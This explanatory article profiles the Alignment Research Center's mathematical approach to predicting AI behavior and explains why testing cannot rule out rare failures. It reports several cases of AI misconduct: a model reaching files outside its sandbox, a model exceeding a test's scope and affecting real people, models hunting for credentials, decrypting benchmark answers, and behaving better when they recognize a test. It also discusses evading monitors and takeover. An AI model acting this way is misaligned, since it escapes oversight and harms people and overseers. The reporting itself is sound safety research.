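# The Berkeley Mathematicians Trying to Predict AI Behavior: The Alignment Research Center and Its Methods

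## The New York Times profile and the group behind it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that looks for mathematical ways to predict what an AI system will do. Its researchers want to calculate a system's behavior from the numbers inside it, much as an engineer uses drawings to calculate the load a bridge can carry. The usual alternative is to run the system many times and count what happens. In November 2026, *The New York Times* profiled a small Berkeley group that includes the physicist Mike Winer and hopes to find such methods before AI systems become uncontrollable. Winer's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him at ARC.

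Other mathematicians also turned to AI safety in 2026. That summer Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and immediately announced that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026), *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recounts that Tsimerman saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing and feared that AI could kill everyone. In September Tsimerman announced a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medalist, joined its advisory panel. The case for bringing in mathematicians rests on the size of the stakes. If their work lowered the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Tsimerman concedes that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more, especially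 in the short term. His article for *Time*, Tsimerman (2026), *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, presents mathematics as critical to understanding a technology "in a precise, reproducible, and rigorous way." ARC has a specific proposal for what that mathematics should compute.

### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The input, a sentence or a picture, enters as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by a table of adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to each sum. The results are the layer's activations, and they become the input to the next layer, which does the same thing with weights of its own. In symbols, the second layer computes

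h₂ = φ(W₂h₁),

where h₁ is the list of activations from the first layer, W₂ is the second layer's table of weights and φ is the fixed function. A common choice of φ leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a single unit, or neuron, with weights 2 and −3. If it receives the activations 1 and 1, its sum is −1 and it passes on 0. If the first activation rises to 2, the sum is 1 and the neuron passes on 1. A network built only from layers like these is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the kind for which ARC has its best results. Large language models contain such layers along with other machinery, and their final output is a score for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next.

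A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them automatically. The developer runs the network on an example and computes a number called the loss, which measures how far the output is from the desired one. The developer then uses calculus to find, for all the weights at once, whether slightly increasing or decreasing each one would lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step in that direction. Researchers call this gradient descent, and they repeat it over enormous numbers of examples until the loss is low.

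The developer ends up with a complete record of the network's weights and can rerun any calculation exactly, but can't work out the network's behavior from the weights without running it. An ordinary computer program may be very complicated too, but people wrote it in pieces, and other people can take it apart into the same pieces. A weight has no meaning of its own, because its effect depends on which neurons before and after it are active. A layer of only 100 neurons allows as many as 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of active and inactive neurons, far too many to check one at a time. So although anyone can measure a language model's success rate on algebra by giving it a thousand problems and counting the correct answers, nobody can derive that rate from the weights.

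The Alignment Research Center describes its mission as aligning future machine learning systems with human interests, which in practice means training models to be helpful and honest when they might otherwise manipulate or deceive. Alignment is hard to verify because a low training loss shows only that a model did well on its training examples. A model that is honest everywhere and one that is honest only where someone checks its answers can have the same training loss. The difference lies somewhere in the weights, in a form that no one can yet read.

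### From latent knowledge to numerical estimates

Paul Christiano founded ARC in April 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* entry. He holds a doctorate in statistical learning theory from Berkeley and previously ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits him with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback there, a method in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. An obvious weakness is that people can only prefer what looks good to them.

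ARC's best-known early project, eliciting latent knowledge, directly addressed that weakness. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an account by a visitor trained in statistical physics, gives the example of a model that predicts camera footage to help prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model correctly predicts footage in which everything looks fine, because that is what the camera will show. The model's activations may also contain information that the footage no longer matches the room, and the task is to get the model to report it. The visitor found this convincing as philosophy but had trouble turning it into an experiment on any existing model.

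ARC had a second, more practical team that tested what new AI models could do. That team split off in 2023 and became METR, a nonprofit evaluator, while the theorists stayed at ARC.

In 2025 ARC reorganized its work around a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture holds that a calculation based on a network's structure can estimate its average output at least as well as running the network on random inputs, with the same amount of computation. In a post listed by ARC, one of its researchers called that year's progress the fastest since the researcher's first internship there in 2022. The change makes sense because a computer can measure the error in a predicted average, while people can argue indefinitely about whether a model "knows" that a camera has been hacked. The new questions were also small enough to hand to outsiders. In 2026 ARC and the contest platform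 AIcrowd opened a public competition to improve ARC's algorithms for MLPs with random weights.

The field of AI safety closest to ARC's work is mechanistic interpretability, whose practitioners look inside trained networks for recognizable parts, such as the induction head, a small circuit in language models. If the sequence AB has appeared earlier in a text, this circuit makes B a more likely continuation the next time A appears. A researcher can look at such a circuit and say what it does. ARC also aims to explain networks from the inside, and MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a page from a training program for safety researchers, describes ARC's work as a "systematic and theoretically grounded approach" to interpretability. But ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can turn into a number, and cares less about whether a person would find them illuminating.

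Christiano was away from ARC for part of this period, serving as technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and then at its government successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he still advises. By July 2026 he was back as ARC's executive director, and Jacob Hilton remained vice president of research. In November Patel reported that Christiano had also recently joined OpenAI's board, so the head of a small safety nonprofit now helps govern one of the companies whose models it hopes to make predictable. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about one in ten.

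ARC works out of Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that housed fifteen to twenty AI safety groups when a visitor spent two weeks there and wrote about it. Daily life resembled that of a university computer science lab, with regular meetings, papers, talks and a lot of arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. New researchers usually start with a ten-week trial, and ARC looks for people from computer science, mathematics and theoretical physics. Victor Lecomte, for instance, wrote a Stanford doctorate on computational complexity and other theoretical computer science before he turned to AI safety. ARC's funders have included Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Project, a grant program of the UK AI Security Institute.

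### Winer's route from physics

Winer came to ARC from physics. He won a silver medal for the United States at the 2014 International Physics Olympiad and a $150,000 first prize in the Intel Science Talent Search in 2015. He studied physics at MIT and earned his doctorate at the University of Maryland in 2024 with a dissertation on quantum chaos. He then spent a year as a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and was already affiliated with ARC while there.

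Much of his research concerned spin glasses. In an ordinary magnet, atoms tend to line up with their neighbors. In a spin glass, some pairs tend to line up and others tend to point in opposite directions, in a random mix, and no arrangement satisfies every pair. Physicists can't follow each atom, so they work out what the statistics of the random interactions imply for the material as a whole, and they often get accurate answers.

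Predicting the behavior of a neural network with random weights is a similar problem, since the network also consists of many simple parts connected at random. Winer had been working on this link before he joined ARC full time. In 2024 he and two Maryland colleagues wrote a paper treating neural networks as spin models, and in 2025 he and Boris Hanin published *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians*. (A Hamiltonian is the function that gives a physical system's energy.) His talks at Yale and the City University of New York that year were both about estimating the outputs of neural networks. MATS's *Michael Winer (Mike Winer)* describes his field as the study of how large numbers of objects obeying simple rules produce behavior such as magnetism, glassiness, "or scoring 87% on GPQA," a test of graduate-level science questions.

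The interactions in a spin glass are random, but the weights of a network that scores 87% on a science exam are not, because training has given them structure. Any statistical method that ignores this structure will give wrong answers about the behavior that matters.

### The hoped-for pipeline

Winer's answer is to catch the structure on its way in. In June 2026 he laid out the whole plan in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, with the warning that he was speaking for himself and not for his colleagues. It goes like this:

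1. Monitor a model during training and detect structure as training adds it to the weights.
2. Convert the structure into "advice," extra information in a form that an estimating algorithm can use.
3. Give the estimator the weights, the advice, and a description of the input distribution, meaning which inputs the model will meet and how often.
4. Estimate the probability of catastrophic failure. This could be a direct disaster such as a coup, or an indirect one, such as sabotage of the training of a newer model that then carries out the coup.
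5. Train the model against that estimate until the number is acceptably small.

The approach is attractive because its estimate comes from facts about the algorithm the model has learned, so researchers don't have to wait for even one catastrophe to show up in testing.

Winer's reason for watching the training, rather than just analyzing the finished weights, comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an observer with realistic computing power learns nothing from the finished code beyond what the program outputs for each input. If a model's weights ended up scrambled like that, analyzing them afterward would be hopeless, but an observer who had followed the training from the start could have noted each piece of structure as it went in. Suppose a model learns that some compound makes refrigerators work better but also ruins the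 ozone layer, and no human knows this. If the advice drawn from training includes the same fact, the estimator can count the damage when the model recommends the compound. The plan depends heavily on training supplying advice this complete, and no one has shown that it can.

The last step, training a network to lower the estimate, is hard for a different reason. It rewards any change that lowers the estimate, including one that only exploits a mistake in the estimator. An estimator that is accurate for ordinary networks may therefore fail during this training, so Winer asks for one that is "adversarially robust."

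The estimators are the most developed part of the plan. For MLPs with random weights and random inputs, ARC has an algorithm that computes the average output more efficiently than sampling does. Real inputs are harder because no analysis of a model's weights can show how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to measure that. Winer thinks relying on these measurements is safe because, barring deliberate tampering with the data, the world hasn't been shaped to fool a model's overseers, as the model itself may have been in training. ARC has spent very little time on the details of this step. The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes, but ARC has recently spent little time deciding what a good outcome is, and Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. The plan could also include a tool for telling whether an output looks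 good for the right reasons, but this does not yet exist even as a precise conjecture.

That leaves the first two steps, which are needed to move from random networks to real ones. ARC has no general list of the kinds of structure that training can produce and no settled way of writing structure down as advice. Its best guess is that advice should be some form of compression, a short description of a process that would generate the weights. For AlphaZero, the program that taught itself board games, the description could in principle consist of just the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a starting seed for the random numbers. But running that description means repeating the whole training, so a useful estimator would also need longer descriptions that take less time to run. In the Alignment Research Center post, Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial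 example of this kind. He writes that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag."

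## Why testing cannot rule out rare failures

ARC attempts something this difficult because the failures it worries about are so rare that a tester who runs a model many times and counts the failures will usually see none. This easier method, called sampling or the Monte Carlo method, works very well for common failures. If a model fails 500 times in 10,000 runs, the true rate is almost certainly close to 5%, and the tester can know this without understanding the model's weights.

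### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws N inputs independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about e^(−pN) when p is small. This chance is about 5% when pN equals 3, so a tester who sees no failures in N runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. For a thousand runs, that bound is about 0.3%.

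The tester needs about three million clean runs to get the bound down to one in a million. At that rate, a model that people use a billion times a day could still fail a thousand times a day. Its true failure rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tester can't establish that from the clean runs. To promise less than one expected failure over some period, a tester needs about three times as many clean runs as there will be uses in that period. For a year at a billion uses a day, that is roughly a trillion runs.

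Measuring a small failure rate is harder than bounding it. If a model fails with probability p on each run, a tester expects pN failures in N runs. The count typically varies by about √(pN), so the relative error is about 1/√(pN), and reducing it to 10% takes about 100 observed failures. If the model fails once in a billion runs, collecting that many takes about 10¹¹ runs. In the last step of Winer's plan, developers train a model to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe, so they need to know whether a small change to the weights raised or lowered the rate. They can't tell from testing if they see no failures before or after the change. Other methods can estimate the rate of rare events without waiting for them to occur, and ARC has studied some of these.

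Someone also has to judge each output. That is easy for an arithmetic problem but hard for a long piece of work by a model more capable than its checkers. For the harder case, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a hypothetical committee of GPT-5-level AIs that would do the judging. Even at one cent per run, judging included, 10¹¹ runs would cost a billion dollars. Judges also make mistakes. If the judge misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/N. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 outputs, people will have to check about 300 false alarms for every three million harmless outputs.

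Real test programs are far smaller than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes an automated audit of about 4,100 investigations. In each one, another AI model tries to draw out bad behavior in some scenario. If a behavior never appeared in 4,100 independent runs, the 3/N bound would be about one in 1,400. The comparison is rough, because the investigations are designed to elicit bad behavior and each can contain many conversations. But Anthropic accepts that some behaviors are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterize well, and calls this "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations."

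Testing could easily have missed one incident with Fable 5.1. An outside partner ran the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, from which it could send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model sent code that retrieved files from beyond the sandbox. The partner searched its earlier results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rates the incident low in severity because the model altered nothing outside the evaluation and didn't try to hide its actions. If the behavior occurred in one of every 5,000 runs on average, for example, a test of 1,000 runs would miss it about four times in five.

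A model could also, in principle, fail rarely on purpose, taking a harmful action so seldom that it happened a few times in a large deployment and never in a smaller test. To see whether models can do this, Anthropic told them to take a harmless action, such as naming a variable "foo," 1% of the time. When the prompt supplied a random string they could use to decide, the models occasionally took the action. When they had neither a random string nor a worked-out procedure for generating randomness, no model took it in 4,000 samples. So the strategy seems out of reach for these models without help. When Mythos 5.1 did have a source of randomness, it tended to act less often than instructed. Anthropic does not find this reassuring, because a fixed number of tests is even less likely to catch a rarer action.

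The visitor's account of ARC contrasts a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, which tests might establish, with one of 10⁻³⁰, which they never could. Someone who understood a model well enough might establish the lower rate by showing that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying these gives a probability below 10⁻³⁰. But if the conditions are not independent, because one hidden cause can bring about all three, the true probability could be close to 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10²⁰ times larger.

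### Inputs the tests left out

The 3/N bound also assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. If one conversation in 10,000 is of a kind that the tests never included, the model could fail in every one of those conversations no matter how many tests it had passed. At a billion conversations a day, that would be 100,000 failures.

The UK AI Security Institute ran into a failure of this kind in 2026, while testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the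 test and affected real people and organizations. A failure this common, in about a fifth of runs, would very probably have shown up in a dozen tests of the right kind. Anthropic concedes that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught the recent incidents in cybersecurity testing. It also says that its automated audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and of situations with several AI agents.

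A clean test result for one model can also be weak evidence about its successor, even on identical inputs. Anthropic trains its models to operate a computer through the screen, and some of the training tasks showed a login page without supplying a password, which accidentally rewarded guessing. When Anthropic built a new evaluation around login pages, every production model it tried searched for credentials in every task. Anthropic had checked its training environments for such loopholes, but partly with older models that weren't capable enough to find them. In a later audit, it concluded that about half of its computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible.

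### When the model recognizes the test

Testers can work on improving coverage, but it is harder to know what to do when a model behaves differently because the situation looks like a test. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* reported cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. That makes the capability score unreliable. The concern for safety is that a model may behave well in tests and worse elsewhere.

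A model can come to recognize tests more often without anyone training it to. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined a stage in the training of its o3 model that rewarded success at tasks and included no alignment tests. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as such in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI worries that if a model behaves well because it expects oversight, it will do so only when it expects oversight. It might not expect oversight on a job involving sensitive data, for example, because the developer is less likely to log it.

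Further training can hide the problem without solving it. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, which tempts a model to falsify logs, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the end of that stage and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish the two.

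Later measurements cover a model's activations as well as its written words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behavior. The direction is unclear because, in its analysis of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model behaved well in some transcripts where it internally treated the situation as a test, but took an unauthorized action in others.

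*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November that measured how much models' behavior changes when they are told they are being tested. Models were given a task on which they often cheat, with and without an opening line describing it as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Adding the line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and the post calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a tester who used only the labeled version would measure a rate of about 7% for Fable 5.2, and more runs would make that estimate more precise without revealing the 34% rate on the unlabeled version.

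### Christiano's case that current methods may fail

Christiano thinks the usual response to a failed test could make matters worse. Developers who find bad behavior build training environments that penalize it. The model may then learn to avoid the behavior, or it may learn to avoid the penalty, and the measured failure rate goes down either way. A model that learned to avoid the penalty would get better at escaping notice as training continued, and if it were powerful enough, it could also cheat without a penalty by escaping human control. An AI with ambitious long-term goals of its own might look even better in tests, because looking aligned would get it deployed more widely.

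When he returned to ARC in 2026, Christiano sorted most current alignment research into three groups and explained how each could fail. One group studies generalization, meaning how a model's behavior in training carries over to new situations. Its researchers want to learn how misalignment arises so that developers can adjust training to make it less likely. But very capable models may end up doing whatever training is likely to reward, however developers arrange the details, and then all the adjustments would fail together.

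Another group tries to prevent malicious behavior, either by building monitors and controls that would stop a takeover attempt or by changing training so that it gives no incentive for one. Christiano writes that even optimists about this work typically expect a stage at which people can't recognize a malicious action that an AI assistant points out, because they can't check the claim and don't trust the assistant. He doesn't know when that would happen, but he expects it to make different monitoring methods fail at around the same time.

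The remaining group works on detecting misalignment, through better evaluations or by looking inside models. Detecting misalignment does not fix it. Developers could then put more effort into generalization and control, which might already have reached their limits, or they could slow down. Christiano thinks that delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very hard, even after dramatic evidence of danger.

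He guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. This is close to his probability of an AI takeover, though he regards the similarity as partly a coincidence. The two probabilities can differ because developers could badly apply methods that work in principle, or somebody could find a replacement in time if the methods break down.

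He is doing theory now to develop the replacement. If current methods fail, he expects the world to have months or years to respond, and most people to focus on immediate emergencies. He also wouldn't count on being able to work out a fix from the failures. One of his examples is a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get reward. He thinks a model that tried to take over the US government could be doing much the same thing with more intelligence.

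Much of this argument depends on whether the existing methods would fail together. If they failed independently, the chance of all of them failing would be the product of several small probabilities, as with conditions A, B and C. But Christiano expects a single development, such as models learning to game their training, to undermine many of them at once.

### The case for staying with current methods

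Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, draws a more hopeful lesson from recent experience. In early 2025, he was nervous because models trained heavily by reinforcement learning cheated on coding tests and lied a lot, and he wrote an internal memo about it. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) admits the memo "didn't age well." Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better in automated audits that September than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Simple fixes worked. After Anthropic added some targeted training data, agentic misalignment, a much-discussed type of harmful behavior, dropped to essentially zero and stayed there.

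Leike also has evidence on test recognition. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that was causing a lot of it in Opus 4.5, and the finished model was much less aware of tests and also much less misaligned. If its good behavior had mainly been a reaction to being watched, one would expect it to have become more misaligned. Leike concludes that test recognition has some effect but played a minor role in the year's progress. His argument is good for Opus 4.5 but harder to extend to Fable 5.2, given the drop from 34% to 7%.

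Developers do not rely on tests alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines its alignment assessment with experience from earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and safeguards such as sandboxes and monitoring. Monitoring has a statistical advantage because it observes the inputs that actually occur and its sample grows with use. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found that the model launched other agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.001% of completions. Ruling out a rate of 0.001% beforehand would have taken 300,000 tests without a failure. But monitoring catches a failure only after it has started. That is fine for a bad command that another safeguard can block, but much less reassuring for a catastrophe. The report also lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.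 In September, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low," because the cybersecurity incidents had left it less certain.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees with Leike that more capable models have also become more aligned, but says alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. For example, if a new generation of models halves the failure rate while use grows tenfold, the number of failures grows fivefold. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

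Leike's and Christiano's views on superhuman AI are closer than they first appear. Leike calls aligning it an unsolved problem, because today's methods depend on people reading and understanding what models produce. Once people can't do that, he writes, developers would be trying to improve a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust. He proposes building an AI that is only as good as people at alignment research, checking its work while people can still follow it, and letting it solve the harder problem of aligning superhuman AI. A reader replied under the essay that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. Many copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would prove little.

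## Estimating without proof and without sampling

A proof about a model would cover every input, including the ones testers never thought of, without relying on a sample of inputs or a judge's opinion of the outputs. But proving such a strong result about a large neural network seems infeasible, and for many properties there may be no proof short enough to use. ARC is working on a third method, which mathematicians have long used informally. They work out an estimate from the structure of a problem, treat it as a best guess, and revise it if they notice structure they had missed.

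### Counting twin primes

Among whole numbers near a large number x, about one in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one billion, that is about one in 21. Twin primes are two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The one-in-ln x rule isn't enough to calculate how often x and x + 2 are both prime, because that also depends on how the two events are related. If they are independent, the chance is about 1/(ln x)². The presumption of independence means treating them as independent until someone finds a reason to connect them.

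In this case, whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the chance. The probability that neither of two unrelated numbers is a multiple of 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For x and x + 2, it is only 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The estimate must therefore be multiplied by 1/3 ÷ 4/9 = 3/4. The same reasoning gives factors of 15/16 for the prime 5 and 35/36 for 7. These factors approach 1 so quickly that the product of all of them, including the 2, converges to about 1.32.

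Adding up 1.32/(ln x)² over all numbers below one billion gives about 3,425,000 twin prime pairs, which is very close to the actual count of 3,424,506. The argument isn't a proof, because it doesn't rule out some further connection between x and x + 2.

An estimate like this can be badly wrong if it misses a connection between the numbers. The only neighboring primes are 2 and 3, because one of any two neighboring numbers is even. But the presumption of independence again gives a chance of 1/(ln x)² that x and x + 1 are both prime, which implies infinitely many such pairs.

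*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses these examples to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. One is ordinary chance. The uncorrected estimate predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and finding none or three would not be very surprising. The other is the possibility that someone will notice a connection that overturns the estimate. The probabilities in a heuristic argument measure only the first kind, so an argument can assign a probability of 100% to something false.

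Researchers have used similar arguments on random logic puzzles and on patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules turn cells on and off. But Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports little earlier work on formalizing the rules these arguments follow. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but it has no comparable standard for checking a heuristic argument.

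### A program that takes in arguments

The 2022 paper proposes a standard, a program called a heuristic estimator. It takes a precisely defined number Y, which may be too hard to compute, and a set of formal arguments about Y, and returns a best guess at Y. Unlike a proof checker, which accepts or rejects, it always returns a number, even when it has no arguments. It does not look for arguments itself, so a person or another program has to supply good ones.

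*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its expected value is 4.5 and the estimate for all twenty is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

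Writing G for the estimator, the 2022 paper asks for six properties:

- If Y is a constant, G returns that constant.
- G(aX + bY) equals aG(X) + bG(Y), for any constants a and b and the same set of arguments.
- Anyone who can prove that X is at least zero can turn the proof into an argument that keeps G(X) from being negative, whatever other arguments G receives.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
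- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change it either.
- If no argument connects X and Y, G(XY) equals G(X) × G(Y).

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had all six properties. They show that one plausible candidate, the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds, fails. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nothing else can be proved about them. The product AB lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate is 1/2. The estimates for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also 1/2, so the four estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of these products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the true total is 1. Treating A and B as independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1 gives an estimate of 1/4 for each product and the correct total.

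The list does not require every new argument to improve the estimate, because that would be impossible. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a correct proof has made the estimate worse.

The definition also allows sampling, since a program that averages a thousand runs takes in a problem and returns a number. ARC wants a narrower, deductive kind of estimator. Suppose a sum has 2²⁵⁶ terms, the default estimate for each is 0, and someone computes a thousand of them and gets 7 every time. A sampler would infer that the terms are typically 7. A deductive estimator would raise its estimate of the sum by only 7,000 unless it had an argument for why the terms equal 7.

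The sampler's answer is probably much closer here, and the 2022 paper acknowledges that sampling can be far more convincing than a heuristic argument. It studies deductive estimates partly because some events are too rare to estimate by sampling. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, but for many circuits a heuristic argument can do it in exponentially less time. Sampling also doesn't explain why a system behaves as it does.

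In his Alignment Research Center post, Winer applies the ban on sampling to a network's parts as well. If two neurons are active together on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimate can't treat them as correlated in general unless the weights explain why. Winer hopes that this will help with deceptive models, because good behavior on the inputs that were tried would not count as evidence. He admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic." He notes that analyzing one neuron at a time would not be enough, because deception would arise from how the neurons interact.

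### Carrying correlations through a circuit

The 2022 paper includes one estimator that works in detail, for arithmetic circuits. An arithmetic circuit is a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. Take two independent inputs, z₁ and z₂, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The circuit computes

a = z₁ + z₂

b = 1 + z₂

y = a × b,

and the problem is to find the average of y.

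The simplest method carries only the averages forward. The average of a is 0 and the average of b is 1, so assuming a and b are independent gives an average of 0 × 1 = 0 for y. But multiplying out gives y = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂ + z₂². The first three terms average 0 and z₂² averages 1, so the true average is 1. The method fails because a and b both contain z₂ and tend to be large together.

The remedy is to carry covariances forward too. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is zero if they are independent. The calculation now goes like this:

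1. The covariance of z₂ with itself is its variance, 1. The covariance of z₁ and z₂ is 0.
2. Adding a constant doesn't change a covariance, so b = 1 + z₂ also has covariance 1 with z₂ and covariance 0 with z₁.
3. Covariances add, so the covariance of a = z₁ + z₂ with b is 0 + 1 = 1.
4. The average of a × b is the product of the averages plus the covariance, or 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

This is the right answer, and the method never ran the circuit on any input.

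Covariances are no longer enough in longer circuits. Suppose a circuit multiplies together three copies of s = z₂², which has mean 1 and variance 2. A method that uses only means and covariances gives 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, but the true average of z₂⁶ is 15. The missing 8 is the third cumulant of s. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. The first is the mean, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and each higher order measures connections among more quantities, which the lower orders don't capture. For a Gaussian, all cumulants above second order are zero, which is why the method worked until it reached s.

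Cumulant propagation extends the method to any order. It updates the cumulants at each addition and multiplication, and treats any it isn't tracking as zero. This generalizes the presumption of independence. ARC has since adapted the method to neural networks with random weights (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*).

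Tracking every cumulant soon takes a lot of computation, because a circuit with 10,000 steps has about 50 million pairs of quantities and more than 160 billion triples. In this setting, an argument is a list of the cumulants worth tracking. Winer's "advice" has the same purpose for a trained network.

Leaving cumulants out can produce impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z, but the covariance of X and Z is unknown. If the estimator sets it to zero, it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2. A one-line proof shows that a square can't have a negative average, so cumulant propagation fails to respect proofs, although it has the other five properties.

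A sensible repair in this example is to assume that X and Z have a covariance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because if X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, then X probably resembles Z. This raises the estimate to 0.42. For higher-order cumulants, the 2022 paper had no repair that avoided an exponential increase in computing time. Replacing negative estimates with zero would discard the information used to compute them and could break the rule that estimates add.

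### Errors that cannot be predicted

Respect for proofs and additivity are not enough. Neyman found an algorithm for logical circuits that satisfies both, but uninformative arguments can shift its estimates. The 2024 paper therefore looks for a further requirement, starting from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised the estimate.

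Ordinary probability has a precise version of this, the law of iterated expectations. A forecaster who expects tomorrow's forecast to be 70% should forecast 70% today. For a heuristic estimator, the corresponding property is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a smaller set contained in it. In the example of the square roots, an estimator that has seen only the proof about √101 estimates the sum at 90.5. Its estimate of what it will say after the proof about √102 should also be 90.5, even though the actual answer will be 90.

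A second property, error orthogonality, requires that the error in an estimate of Y look uncorrelated with the estimator's existing estimates of other quantities. If the estimate of Y tended to be too low whenever the estimate of X was high, adding a small fraction of the X estimate to it would improve it.

Both properties are appealing but hard to use. A programmer could satisfy the first by adding a special rule that returns G's present estimate whenever the input is about its future one, without making G any better at ordinary problems. Even the simplest instance of either property contains G itself, so neither determines what G should return for a simple sum or product.

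So Christiano and colleagues tried a more concrete test, which requires the estimator's errors to average zero over a chosen distribution of problems and to be uncorrelated with a given set of simpler estimates. Linear regression, the standard way of fitting a weighted sum to data, can pass this test in principle, but it requires the correlations between the simpler estimates. They prove that, for products of Gaussian variables, computing the correlation between just two estimates can be #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle.

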